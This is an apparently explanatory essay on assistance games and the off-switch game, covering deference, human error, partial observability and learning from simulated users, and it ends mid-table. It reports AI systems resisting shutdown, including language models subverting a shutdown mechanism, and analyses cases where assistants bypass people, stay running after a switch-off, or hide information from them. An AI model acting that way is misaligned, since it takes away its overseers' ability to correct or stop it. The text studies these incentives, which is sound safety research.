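If the players can agree on a code before the first round, they can reduce the total to about $T^{1/2}$. Whenever the person changes her policy, she first performs an agreed random sequence of actions to announce the change, then spells out the assistant's new policy in code. With two mugs, two drinks and a million rounds, the announcement takes 40 rounds and the policy takes two. The chance that she ever produces the announcement by accident is less than one in a million. No method can improve on $T^{1/2}$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the total is that large even in the simple problem of guessing which of two nearly equally common drinks she wants more often.

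Both guarantees use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. To see where this limit comes from, suppose that the person still has only two mugs, but the assistant can serve many set breakfasts and she has six equally likely wishes. Three of the breakfasts are:

| Breakfast | Wishes it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

The best policy assigns A to one mug and B to the other, which satisfies all six wishes. An assistant that starts with the most popular breakfast, C, can satisfy only five. With 50 signals and thousands of breakfasts, there are far too many combinations to check. Finding the best combination is the *maximum coverage problem*. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

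A 63% guarantee is possible because each extra breakfast adds less when the other breakfasts already satisfy more wishes. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*, and efficient approximation methods already existed for problems that have it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the problem of choosing the assistant's policy has this property in every game of the kind they study.

They also prove that no efficient learning method can guarantee a larger fraction in all these games unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. RP contains the problems in NP for which an efficient randomised algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with at least some fixed probability. Most researchers consider it very unlikely that such algorithms can solve every problem in NP, as RP = NP would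 imply. Players can do much better in easy games, since the limit concerns the hardest ones.

The guarantees give little indication of how quickly an assistant would learn in practice. In the game with two mugs and two drinks, even if the unstated constant in the $T^{3/4}$ bound is 1, the bound doesn't guarantee any reward until after more than 200 million rounds. Real learning could be much faster, since the bound covers the worst case. The running time also grows with the number of possible goals, which makes the algorithm too slow for the Minecraft game. And a real person would have to change her behaviour as rarely and as systematically as the algorithm does.

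The goals must not depend on what the players do, either. Suppose there are three drinks and two mugs, and each morning an opponent who knows how the players choose decides which drink the person wants. The opponent can always pick a drink that the players will get right at most half the time, while in hindsight some fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. However long the players practise, they lose at least a sixth of the reward per round on average compared with that code.

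### What training does not settle

All these methods aim at an assistant that acts well under uncertainty about the person's goal. Rohin Shah thinks highly of the assistance-game framework, but one reason he gives for not working on it is that the most capable systems may come from scaling up deep learning. Training would then amount to a search for a program that scores well on the training examples, and the learned program would do the reasoning. To provide the safety expected from the theory, that program would have to track what people might want and narrow the possibilities by observing them. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training inputs, and programs that reason very differently can behave identically on those inputs.

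In the kitchen, one program might maintain a belief about which drink the person wants, while another follows the rule "if the coffee tin is on the counter, brew coffee, otherwise brew tea". If the person takes down exactly one tin every morning in training, the two programs earn the same reward. If the person later takes down both tins to clean the shelf, the first program has a reason to wait or ask, but the second brews coffee.

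Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI relied on explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero does so only partly. Its search explicitly uses predictions about the goal, but its network can also act without the search, and nothing in its training requires it to use those predictions in that case.

One reply to Shah is to train language models in assistance games, so that they encounter many situations where the goal is unclear. Laidlaw and colleagues propose having one model play a person with a hidden task and another judge the outcome. This training makes careful behaviour more likely, but it still rewards only behaviour, so it does not answer Shah's objection directly.

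Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tried something very close to this recipe in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took intents from real conversations with chatbots, such as rewriting a text concisely, and gave each one to a simulated user. The assistant, a small language model, received only the user's messages. After at most five exchanges, two other models that were given the intent scored the conversation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on the average score.

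The researchers kept everything else the same and changed only the simulated user. One version was an ordinary language model with instructions to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages from real users. In a study with 283 people, participants compared the resulting assistants:

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the original assistant | 50.6% |
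| Trained with the model of real users, against the original assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's reward in simulation but made no detectable difference to real people. Suh and colleagues say this is because the simulated user's messages are predictable, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduces a language model trained to behave like a user, likewise warns that ordinary assistant models are too cooperative when they play the user.

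On a benchmark of real users' requests, enlarging the model of real users raised the trained assistant's win rate against the original from 68% to 75%, while enlarging the role-playing model brought no clear gain. Training with the model of real users helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, and had no significant advantage over training with the role-playing model in mathematics or programming. These results fit Shah's point that good behaviour in training need not carry over, but they also show that more realistic training helps.

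Other researchers have changed different parts of the recipe. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask questions by hiding parts of a complete specification, and varies how much is hidden and how much interaction the assistant may use. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) drops the separate judge and takes the reward from the simulated user. The resulting assistants met more of the requirements on a benchmark's checklists than assistants trained with a judge, and training took much less computation. But the judge is there so that the assistant gains nothing by fooling the simulated user, and a checklist score cannot show whether removing the judge brings that incentive back.

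A more direct response to Shah's objection is to keep the uncertainty outside the learned program. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, writes out its belief about the user's intent so a developer can read it. But that belief still comes from a language model, which is itself a learned program.

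## Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be switched off

A machine with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

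Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it allows people to correct it, change it or shut it down. An assistance game can make an assistant corrigible without rewarding it for obedience, because the person's decision to switch it off is evidence of what she wants.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The assistant is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room, which is worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

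- It can act without asking. This covers every way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch.
- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits. She then either allows the action or switches the assistant off.
- It can switch itself off.

The payoffs, which both players share, are:

| Assistant's choice | If she would allow the action | If she would switch the assistant off |
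|---|---|---|
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$ to her. The assistant's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Δ is the average reward if the assistant defers, minus the average reward if it acts or switches itself off, whichever is higher. The assistant should defer if Δ is positive.

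Suppose that the person never makes a mistake. She allows the action if $U$ is zero or more and switches the assistant off if $U$ is negative, so deferring always earns the larger of $U$ and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative:

1. The larger of $U$ and 0 is never less than $U$, so deferring earns at least as much on average as acting.
2. It is never less than 0 either, so deferring earns at least as much as switching itself off.
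3. If the action might be bad, deferring sometimes earns more than acting and never earns less, so its average is strictly higher.
4. If the action might be good, deferring has a strictly higher average than switching itself off, for the same reason.

An assistant that thinks the action might be good or bad therefore has a positive incentive to defer.

### Two hotels

Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, and Neth (2025) extends the example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The assistant thinks the booking's value to the person is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant defers, there is a 60% chance the person approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Deferring is worth 8 more because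 it lets her refuse the 40% of bookings that would be bad for her, which have an average value of −20.

Neth repeats the calculation for a hotel worth between −10 and 90. The assistant is now 90% sure that its user would like it. Booking is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The theorem still holds, but the gain from deferring has fallen from 8 to 0.5. Even a small drawback to asking could outweigh it.

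An assistant that is certain of a person's preferences gains nothing by deferring to her. If it knows that the booking is worth 10 and that she never errs, deferring and booking are both worth 10. If it knows that she would wrongly refuse 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.5, so it books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that when an assistant is certain of her preferences, deferring is optimal only if she never errs. An assistant could start out uncertain and become certain as it learns.

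### A choice and a chance event

The assistant must also understand that the person uses the switch for a reason. Suppose it correctly predicts a 60% chance that she will approve the first hotel, but treats her approval as unrelated to the hotel's value to her. Deferring then seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 it expects from booking immediately, so it books without asking. If it understands that she approves exactly when the booking is good for her, deferring is worth 18, even though the chance of approval is still 60%.

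If a random event lets the action through with probability $p$, deferring is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$ to the assistant, which is never more than the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an event to a lightning strike. They note that an earlier formulation of the shutdown problem, by Nate Soares and others in 2015, could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. To give the assistant a positive incentive to defer, a designer has to give it a model of why people press the switch as well as how often they do.

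### Free information

The person's answer tells the assistant whether $U$ is positive or negative, so the theorem resembles a general result about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, someone who can learn something free of charge before making a decision should never expect to do worse by learning it:

$$\sum_{E} P(E)\, \max_{f}\, \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \max_{f}\, \mathbb{E}[f]$$

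Here $f$ is an available option and $E$ is something the decision-maker might learn. She chooses the option that looks best now on the right side, and learns $E$ before choosing on the left. As with REVOIR's questions, she can still choose as she would have without the answer. For the first hotel, the options are to book or not to book, $E$ is "yes" or "no", and the left side is 18 and the right side is 10.

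*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved the result, in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

Good's theorem requires that learning neither reduce the reward nor change the options or their values. It also requires that the decision-maker maximise expected reward and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. The off-switch theorem further requires that the person answer correctly.

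### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next consider a person who is Boltzmann-rational. For a choice between an action worth $U$ and a switch-off worth 0, the formula becomes

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}$$

As before, a higher β means a more reliable person. (*The Off-Switch Game* uses the inverse, so its β measures how unreliable she is.) For the two hotels, the formula gives these values:

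| | Hotel worth −40 to 60 | Hotel worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| Defer, β = 0.2 | 17.6 | 40.2 |
| Defer, β = 0.1 | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| Defer, β = 0.05 | 13.7 | 37.2 |
| Defer to someone who answers at random, β = 0 | 5 | 20 |

A person with β = 0.1 gives the wrong answer 14% of the time about the first hotel and 11% of the time about the second. The assistant should still ask her about the first hotel, but it does better by booking the second without asking.

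If the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

The person corrects the assistant when she overrules its best guess, for example by switching it off when μ is positive. The second part is what the assistant would expect to lose if her corrections were unrelated to $U$, and the first part is what it gains because they are related. The slope $\pi'(U)$ is how much more likely she is to allow the action when it becomes slightly better, so the first part is large when the assistant is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on the action's value.

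For example, suppose the person never errs and the assistant's best guess is that the action is worth 10. Deferring gains 0.04 if σ is 5, 0.8 if σ is 10, and 4.0 if σ is 20. If the best guess is 0, the second part is zero, and the assistant should defer to anyone whose decisions are even slightly better than chance.

Sometimes an assistant should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The formula gives the right answer here, but only because the car is right about both its task and its passenger. A car that was wrongly confident of its route or underestimated its passenger could ignore a sensible adult for the same reason.

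Designers can't avoid the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because an assistant that knows very little about what a person wants can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds an assistant for customers with different preferences. The assistant receives a noisy indication of what its customer wants, and the designer can make it more hesitant by having it treat this evidence as less reliable than it is. The assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

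### The kinds of mistakes that matter

The split formula applies only to a normal belief, and the table only to Boltzmann mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and reduce the assistant's decision to five numbers:

- the probability $p$ that the action is good for the person
- its average benefit $g$ if it is good
- its average harm $h$ if it is bad
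- the probability $r_g$ that she decides correctly if it is good
- the probability $r_b$ that she decides correctly if it is bad

Acting is better than deferring when

$$p\,(1 - r_g)\,g \;>\; (1-p)\,r_b\,h$$

The left side is the benefit her mistaken refusals would lose, and the right side is the harm her correct refusals would prevent. Her mistaken approvals affect neither side, because the assistant would have taken the same action without asking. They matter only when the assistant compares deferring with switching itself off.

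Suppose the person is equally likely to err whether the hotel is good or bad. The assistant should then defer on the first hotel unless she errs more than 31% of the time, and on the second unless she errs more than 1.2% of the time. If instead she never rejects a good hotel, deferring is at least as good as acting, however often she approves a bad one.

Designers therefore need to make refusals reliable to preserve the assistant's incentive to defer. For example, a cover over the switch would prevent accidental presses, but it must not make deliberate ones much harder.

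An assistant needs to know more than a person's error rates if she is more likely to err when little is at stake than when a lot is, although Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of human error. A Boltzmann-rational person errs mostly in close cases, where mistakes matter little. With β = 0.1, the true value of deferring about the first hotel is 16.5, but calculating it from the five numbers gives 14.6. An assistant that knows only her error rates, and not which mistakes she makes, would therefore defer too rarely.

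### What asking costs

The theorem assumes there is no penalty for taking up the person's attention. If there is one, asking about the first hotel is worthwhile if the penalty is below 8, but asking about the second is worthwhile only if it is below 0.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages carry a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes.

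They conclude that a person who wants to keep the off switch should not penalise the assistant for sending messages. But if the assistant ignores the real burden its messages place on her, it will interrupt her more often than its help justifies. Making questions short and easy to answer would strengthen its incentive to ask without hiding that burden from it.

Waiting can also lose the opportunity. The assistant should still ask about the first hotel if the risk of it selling out while the person thinks is below 44%, but for the second hotel the limit is again about 1.2%. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AI systems remain corrigible when several of them interact. Suppose two nations each have a system that would wait for approval if it were the only one. If each system expects that the other may act first, both may act without asking.

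Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a sofa cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be almost useless. A robot that takes into account the burden of its questions will sometimes act without asking when it is fairly sure of an action. In the original game this counts as bypassing the person, because acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move. In a real machine they can be separate, so a designer can let the robot rinse plates without permission and still include an off switch that works at any time.

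### More than one round

In the original game, an assistant that obeys a switch-off loses only the action the person has just rejected. If the game continues, the assistant also loses every later chance to help. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. For example, if the assistant proposes an expensive hotel and the person switches it off, it can conclude that she doesn't want this hotel, but she might still want a cheaper one. So if it can choose whether to comply, it expects to do better by staying on, doing nothing for one round and then proposing the cheaper hotel.

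Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects one proposal but keeps the assistant running. If she never errs and tells it to switch off instead, the assistant can conclude that nothing else it might propose would help her either, so it has no reason to stay on.

This solution again relies on the person answering correctly, which is harder when the assistant proposes a long plan with many branches. She might, for example, wrongly reject a good plan 10% of the time. The assistant could ask about one small step at a time, but a plan with 100 steps would then require 100 answers. A reader of the post comments that small steps can also be hard to judge, since a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what they would lead to. One of the post's authors agrees in reply and calls choosing the right scale an unsolved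 problem.

Some protection remains even when the assistant disobeys. In these examples, it usually pauses, waits for more information or acts cautiously, and is unlikely to carry out the proposal that made the person try to switch it off. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how much safety such near-corrigible behaviour provides.

### An assistant that avoids information

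Neth questions whether an assistant would always want the person's answer. Good's theorem assumes that the assistant maximises expected reward, but some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows such a rule may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Rules for agents that lack exact probabilities can also lead them to refuse free information. Designers may want such rules to make an assistant cautious. For example, the robot that avoided lava in *Inverse Reward Design* planned for the worst reward it considered possible.

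Another difficulty is that applying Bayes' rule exactly is NP-hard in general, so a real assistant will have to approximate. Neth argues that an advanced assistant would realise that its updating might go wrong. If it assigns any probability to this, there are situations in which it maximises expected reward by refusing free information.

These objections do not affect the original theorem if the person never errs and her answer takes effect automatically. Deferring then does at least as well as the alternatives in every possible case, however likely each case is, so even a very cautious assistant has no reason to avoid it. The objections apply when the person may err or when the assistant interprets her answer and then decides what to do. This is a reason to let her answer control the action directly, not through the assistant's reasoning.

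### Misheard answers

Even an assistant that satisfies all of Good's conditions may refuse to defer. Neth returns to the hotel worth between −10 and 90 and supposes that the assistant may mishear "yes" as "no" or the reverse. Mishearing affects the decision just as a mistake by the person would, so the assistant books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7 and booking is worth 40. If the assistant asked and heard "no", there would still be a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel:

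$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

Booking would then be worth about 2.8 on average, because a hotel she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want leaves her only 5 worse off. The assistant would therefore book regardless of what it heard.

This is consistent with Good's theorem. An assistant that learns the answer and then makes its own decision expects 40, at least as much as it would get without asking. But an assistant that defers gives up the option of booking after a "no". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their theorem "exactly analogous" to the one about information, but Neth shows that the analogy fails once the answer can be wrong.

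The 1.2% figure is specific to this hotel, but for any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which the assistant is confident enough not to defer. The error can come from a noisy channel, or from the person lying, deceiving herself about what she wants or answering strategically.

One reply is that the assistant shouldn't obey an answer that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts that ignoring such an answer can be reasonable if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing partly because the assistant would defer to the person even if its designers hadn't specified her preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard. Neth applies this to another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that is confident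 people would accept the plan, and thinks it might misunderstand their answer, could carry it out without asking.

Designers could make the assistant assume that answers are never wrong, but it would then draw false conclusions from people's mistakes. Neth adds that such an assistant would do badly at tasks that require an accurate view of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

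Asking the person again can help if her errors are random. With an error rate of 2%, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 0.12% of the time, which is low enough for the assistant to defer about this hotel. Asking again wouldn't help if she is mistaken about her own preferences, because she would give the same wrong answer each time.

### Learning from comparisons

The original game takes the assistant's uncertainty as given. Benavoli and his co-authors analyse a signalling game and derive the uncertainty from what the assistant has learned. The person first sends a set of comparisons between options. The assistant uses them to estimate how much she values each option and how uncertain each estimate is. It then proposes an option that may improve on the status quo, and can act, defer or do nothing.

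The main results carry over. An uncertain assistant always defers to a person who never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, the assistant defers only if it is uncertain and the expected gain is large enough. The paper also proves that, in the basic version of this game, the person gains nothing by sending false comparisons.

Benavoli and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty in 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, as their theorem predicts. Three other assistants represented their uncertainty in different ways but made similar decisions. Even a rough measure of uncertainty is therefore much better than none. They warn against estimating preferences with an ordinary neural network that doesn't measure its uncertainty.

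Whether the assistant defers also depends on which answers the person can give. If she can't tell two similar options apart but has to pick one, she will choose at random and look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues also analyse a version in which she can say that she can't tell. In that version, the only time an assistant that is certain of her preferences has a reason not to defer is when she can't tell the options apart, whereas if she has to pick, it has such a reason whenever she might err.

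### More than one scale of value

All of these results assume that a single number can represent how much the person values an option. But she may judge hotels by both comfort and price, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Benavoli and colleagues show that such a person can look irrational if she must always choose one option.

Suppose one hotel is 6 points better than another for comfort and 4 points worse for price. Each time the assistant asks her to choose, she gives comfort a weight that varies around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights for comfort and price add up to 1. She picks the more comfortable hotel whenever her weight for comfort is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. If one hotel were better for both comfort and price, she would always choose it.

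An assistant that assumes a person ranks all options on a single scale will interpret her changing answers as mistakes. If it also treats its estimate of her preferences as certain, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the comparisons used to train language models usually force people to choose between options.

The proposed remedy is to let the person say that neither option is better and to have the assistant learn several scales. If the person never errs, deferring is then "never dominated", meaning that no alternative is better on every scale. This result is weaker than the original theorem, which showed that deferring was the best option. If acting is better for comfort and deferring is better for price, the assistant cannot use the result to choose between them.

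Benavoli and colleagues also limit the result to cases where one option is better than the other on every scale. Without that limit, it can fail. Suppose a new hotel is equally likely to be 10 points better than the person's present one for comfort and 1 point worse for price, or the reverse. If she keeps her present hotel whenever neither is better on both scales, she will keep it if the assistant defers to her. But the new hotel is on average 4.5 points better on each scale, so the assistant would book it without asking. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a rule that the assistant may not replace the status quo without her approval. The assistant would then defer because of that rule, no matter how uncertain it was.

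## When the person and the assistant see different things

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person knows what the proposed action is worth to her. But an assistant that has read a long program or searched the web for her may know that an action will fail, while she knows only what she wants. In that case, neither can judge the action alone.

### Adding private observations to the game

A *partially observable assistance game* contains everything in the basic game and adds two elements:

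- a set of possible observations for each player
- the probability $O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$ that the person observes $o^H$ and the assistant observes $o^A$, given the new state and the actions they have just taken

The players learn about the state and each other's actions only through these observations, though the person still sees θ. Each player's policy depends on their own past observations and actions, and the person's policy also depends on θ. Because observations depend on actions, each player can affect what the other sees.

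The game is much harder to solve when the person and the assistant see different things. If the assistant has seen something that the person hasn't, she can no longer work out what it believes, and it can only guess what she has seen.

When the person and the assistant see different things, they face the general problem of decentralised control that Bernstein and colleagues studied. Emmons and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy pair is therefore NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. If the players shared everything they saw, they would face a POMDP, which is probably easier. It would be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that even the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, in which the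 assistant sees the state of the world, is PSPACE-complete when actions have no random effects.

### The file-deletion game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds private observations to the off-switch game. The game starts in a random state, and each player receives an observation that may depend on it. The players then have the same choices as in the original game, and their shared payoff depends on the state and whether the action goes ahead.

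The game has only one round, asking carries no penalty, and the person always makes the best decision she can with what she knows. The game therefore leaves out human error and the burden of questions, both of which gave the assistant reasons not to defer in the original game.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job and can see whether it is old code, written for version 1.0, or new code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it is worth:

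| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

New code crashes the old system, while old code on the new system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. Its question tells her nothing about the code, so she has to decide from her version alone. On version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. Now suppose the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She gives the same answers, but the average reward rises from 1 to 7/4:

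| What the assistant does | Average with old code | Average with new code | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Always runs the code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Runs old code, asks about new code | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Always asks and says which code it has | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

When the players cannot exchange messages, only the pair of strategies that earns 7/4 is optimal. An assistant that shares the person's goal may therefore bypass her even though she reasons perfectly. She would give the wrong answer about old code every time, refusing it on version 1.0, where it works, and approving it on version 2.0, where it fails.

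The players don't need to agree on this in advance, because her answers are the same whether or not she knows in which cases the assistant asks. If she does know, she can infer from the question that the code is new. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues generalize the original theorem. They call one party's observation *redundant* if it provides no further information about the state to someone who already knows what the other party observed. They prove that if the assistant's observation is redundant, some optimal policy pair has the assistant always ask, and if the person's is redundant, some optimal pair has the assistant never ask.

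To see why, suppose the person sees everything the assistant sees. For any plan in which the assistant sometimes acts alone, she can work out what it would have done and give the answer that leads to the same outcome, so the players lose nothing if it always asks. The same argument works in reverse if the assistant sees everything she sees, including her preferences. Neither case requires a player to know the whole state. In the file-deletion game, each player knows something the other doesn't, so the result does not apply.

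This result can apply to the game if the person and the assistant can communicate freely. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, the person can make every decision and earn the optimal average reward in the example, which is 2. If she can tell the assistant her version, it can make every decision and earn the same average, but then she is not in charge.

### More information, less deference

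It would be natural to expect an assistant to ask more often as the person learns more or as the assistant learns less. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second file-deletion game. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the assistant can see whether the code is type A or type B:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
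| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. In the optimal pair, the assistant always asks, and she approves only when the number starts with 2. This earns 1 on average. If she can see the full number, the optimal pair earns 4/3 on average, and the assistant now runs type A code without asking.

The reason is that better information changes her answers. Knowing that she has version 1.1, she approves, because type B code gains more there than type A code loses. This makes her answers about type A code worse:

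| What she can see | Type A, if the assistant asks | Type A, if it acts | Type B, if it asks | Type B, if it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Full version number | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

If the assistant had to ask every time, her extra knowledge would still raise the average from 1 to 7/6. But the assistant could do better by not asking about type A code.

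Making the assistant less informed can have the same effect. In another example, the assistant fixes bugs for someone who may be a novice or an expert, and experts often do better without its help. When it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks unless there are many bugs, and the players earn 11/6 on average. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and their average falls to 5/3.

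A message channel that is too narrow can also reduce deference. Suppose the assistant might have seen any of three things. If it can't send messages, asking every time may be best. If it has two possible messages, it may do better to use one for each of two cases and handle the third without asking. With a third possible message, it can report exactly what it saw, and asking every time is optimal again. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which removing one of the person's possible messages makes the assistant ask less often.

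In all these games, the best achievable reward never falls when a player learns more or can send more messages. The players gain new ways to decide when the action goes ahead, and the best of these may involve more questions or fewer. The examples show that deference can fall, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in the real world.

Optimal play may also be too much to expect of a person. Deciding whether any pair of policies in this one-round game reaches a given average payoff is NP-complete, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a simpler person, who decides from her own observation and ignores what the question implies about the assistant's observation. Her policy and the assistant's best response are easy to compute, and both surprising results about information still hold.

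Giving this simpler person more information can even lower the reward. In one example, the players earn 1/2 on average when she has a rough observation and 1/3 when she has a precise one, because the precise one makes her refuse a gamble that the assistant could have made safe. An assistant that could choose what she sees would have a reason to show her less.

### Reasons to hide information

Emmons and colleagues study such incentives in general. They say that an action *interferes with observations* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had it could produce the other by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse. In symbols, the poorer observation has probabilities

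$$\hat P(o \mid s) = \sum_{o'} F(o \mid o')\, P(o' \mid s)$$

where $P$ describes the richer observation and $F$ is the scrambling rule. The rule must be the same for every state $s$, since the person doesn't know the state.

In RLHF, a system can gain approval by hiding its errors. An assistant that shares the person's goal doesn't have that reason to hide things. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software with a 50% chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without an installation log, she shouldn't run it, so she and the assistant earn nothing. With a log, they earn 0.5 on average, so an optimal assistant switches on the log and reveals its failures. But Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere with what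 the person sees.

An assistant may interfere with what a person sees in order to signal what it knows. For example, a person asks her computer to list the available versions of a package and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software, and it can remove versions from the list but cannot send her a message. If four are available and only one works, a random choice from the full list succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, she always succeeds. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves interference. If the assistant can tell her everything it knows, it never needs to interfere for this reason, but Emmons and colleagues caution that reading messages takes time and that people may misunderstand them.

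**To find out what she wants.** A person chooses one of two machines for a computing job, and the assistant later chooses a machine for another job. She strongly prefers either machines with graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones, but the assistant doesn't know which. Both machines for the first job are ordinary ones, from different makers. Choosing the right maker for the first job is worth 1 to her, and choosing the right kind of machine for the second is worth 10.

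If she sees the real choice, she picks the maker she prefers, and the assistant doesn't learn whether she wants GPUs. At even odds, they earn an average of 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, it learns from her choice which kind she wants, but she gets the right maker only half the time. They then earn an average of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

The assistant could avoid this trick if the person used her choice between the makers as a code for the kind of machine she wants. This would be optimal play, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible. If she can state her preference instead, which would be much simpler, the assistant has no reason to interfere. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking her before every decision would be cumbersome when there are many.

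**To spare an error-prone chooser.** A person must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the results are:

| What she reads | Value of the better setting, as she sees it | Chance of a mistake | Average reward |
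|---|---|---|---|
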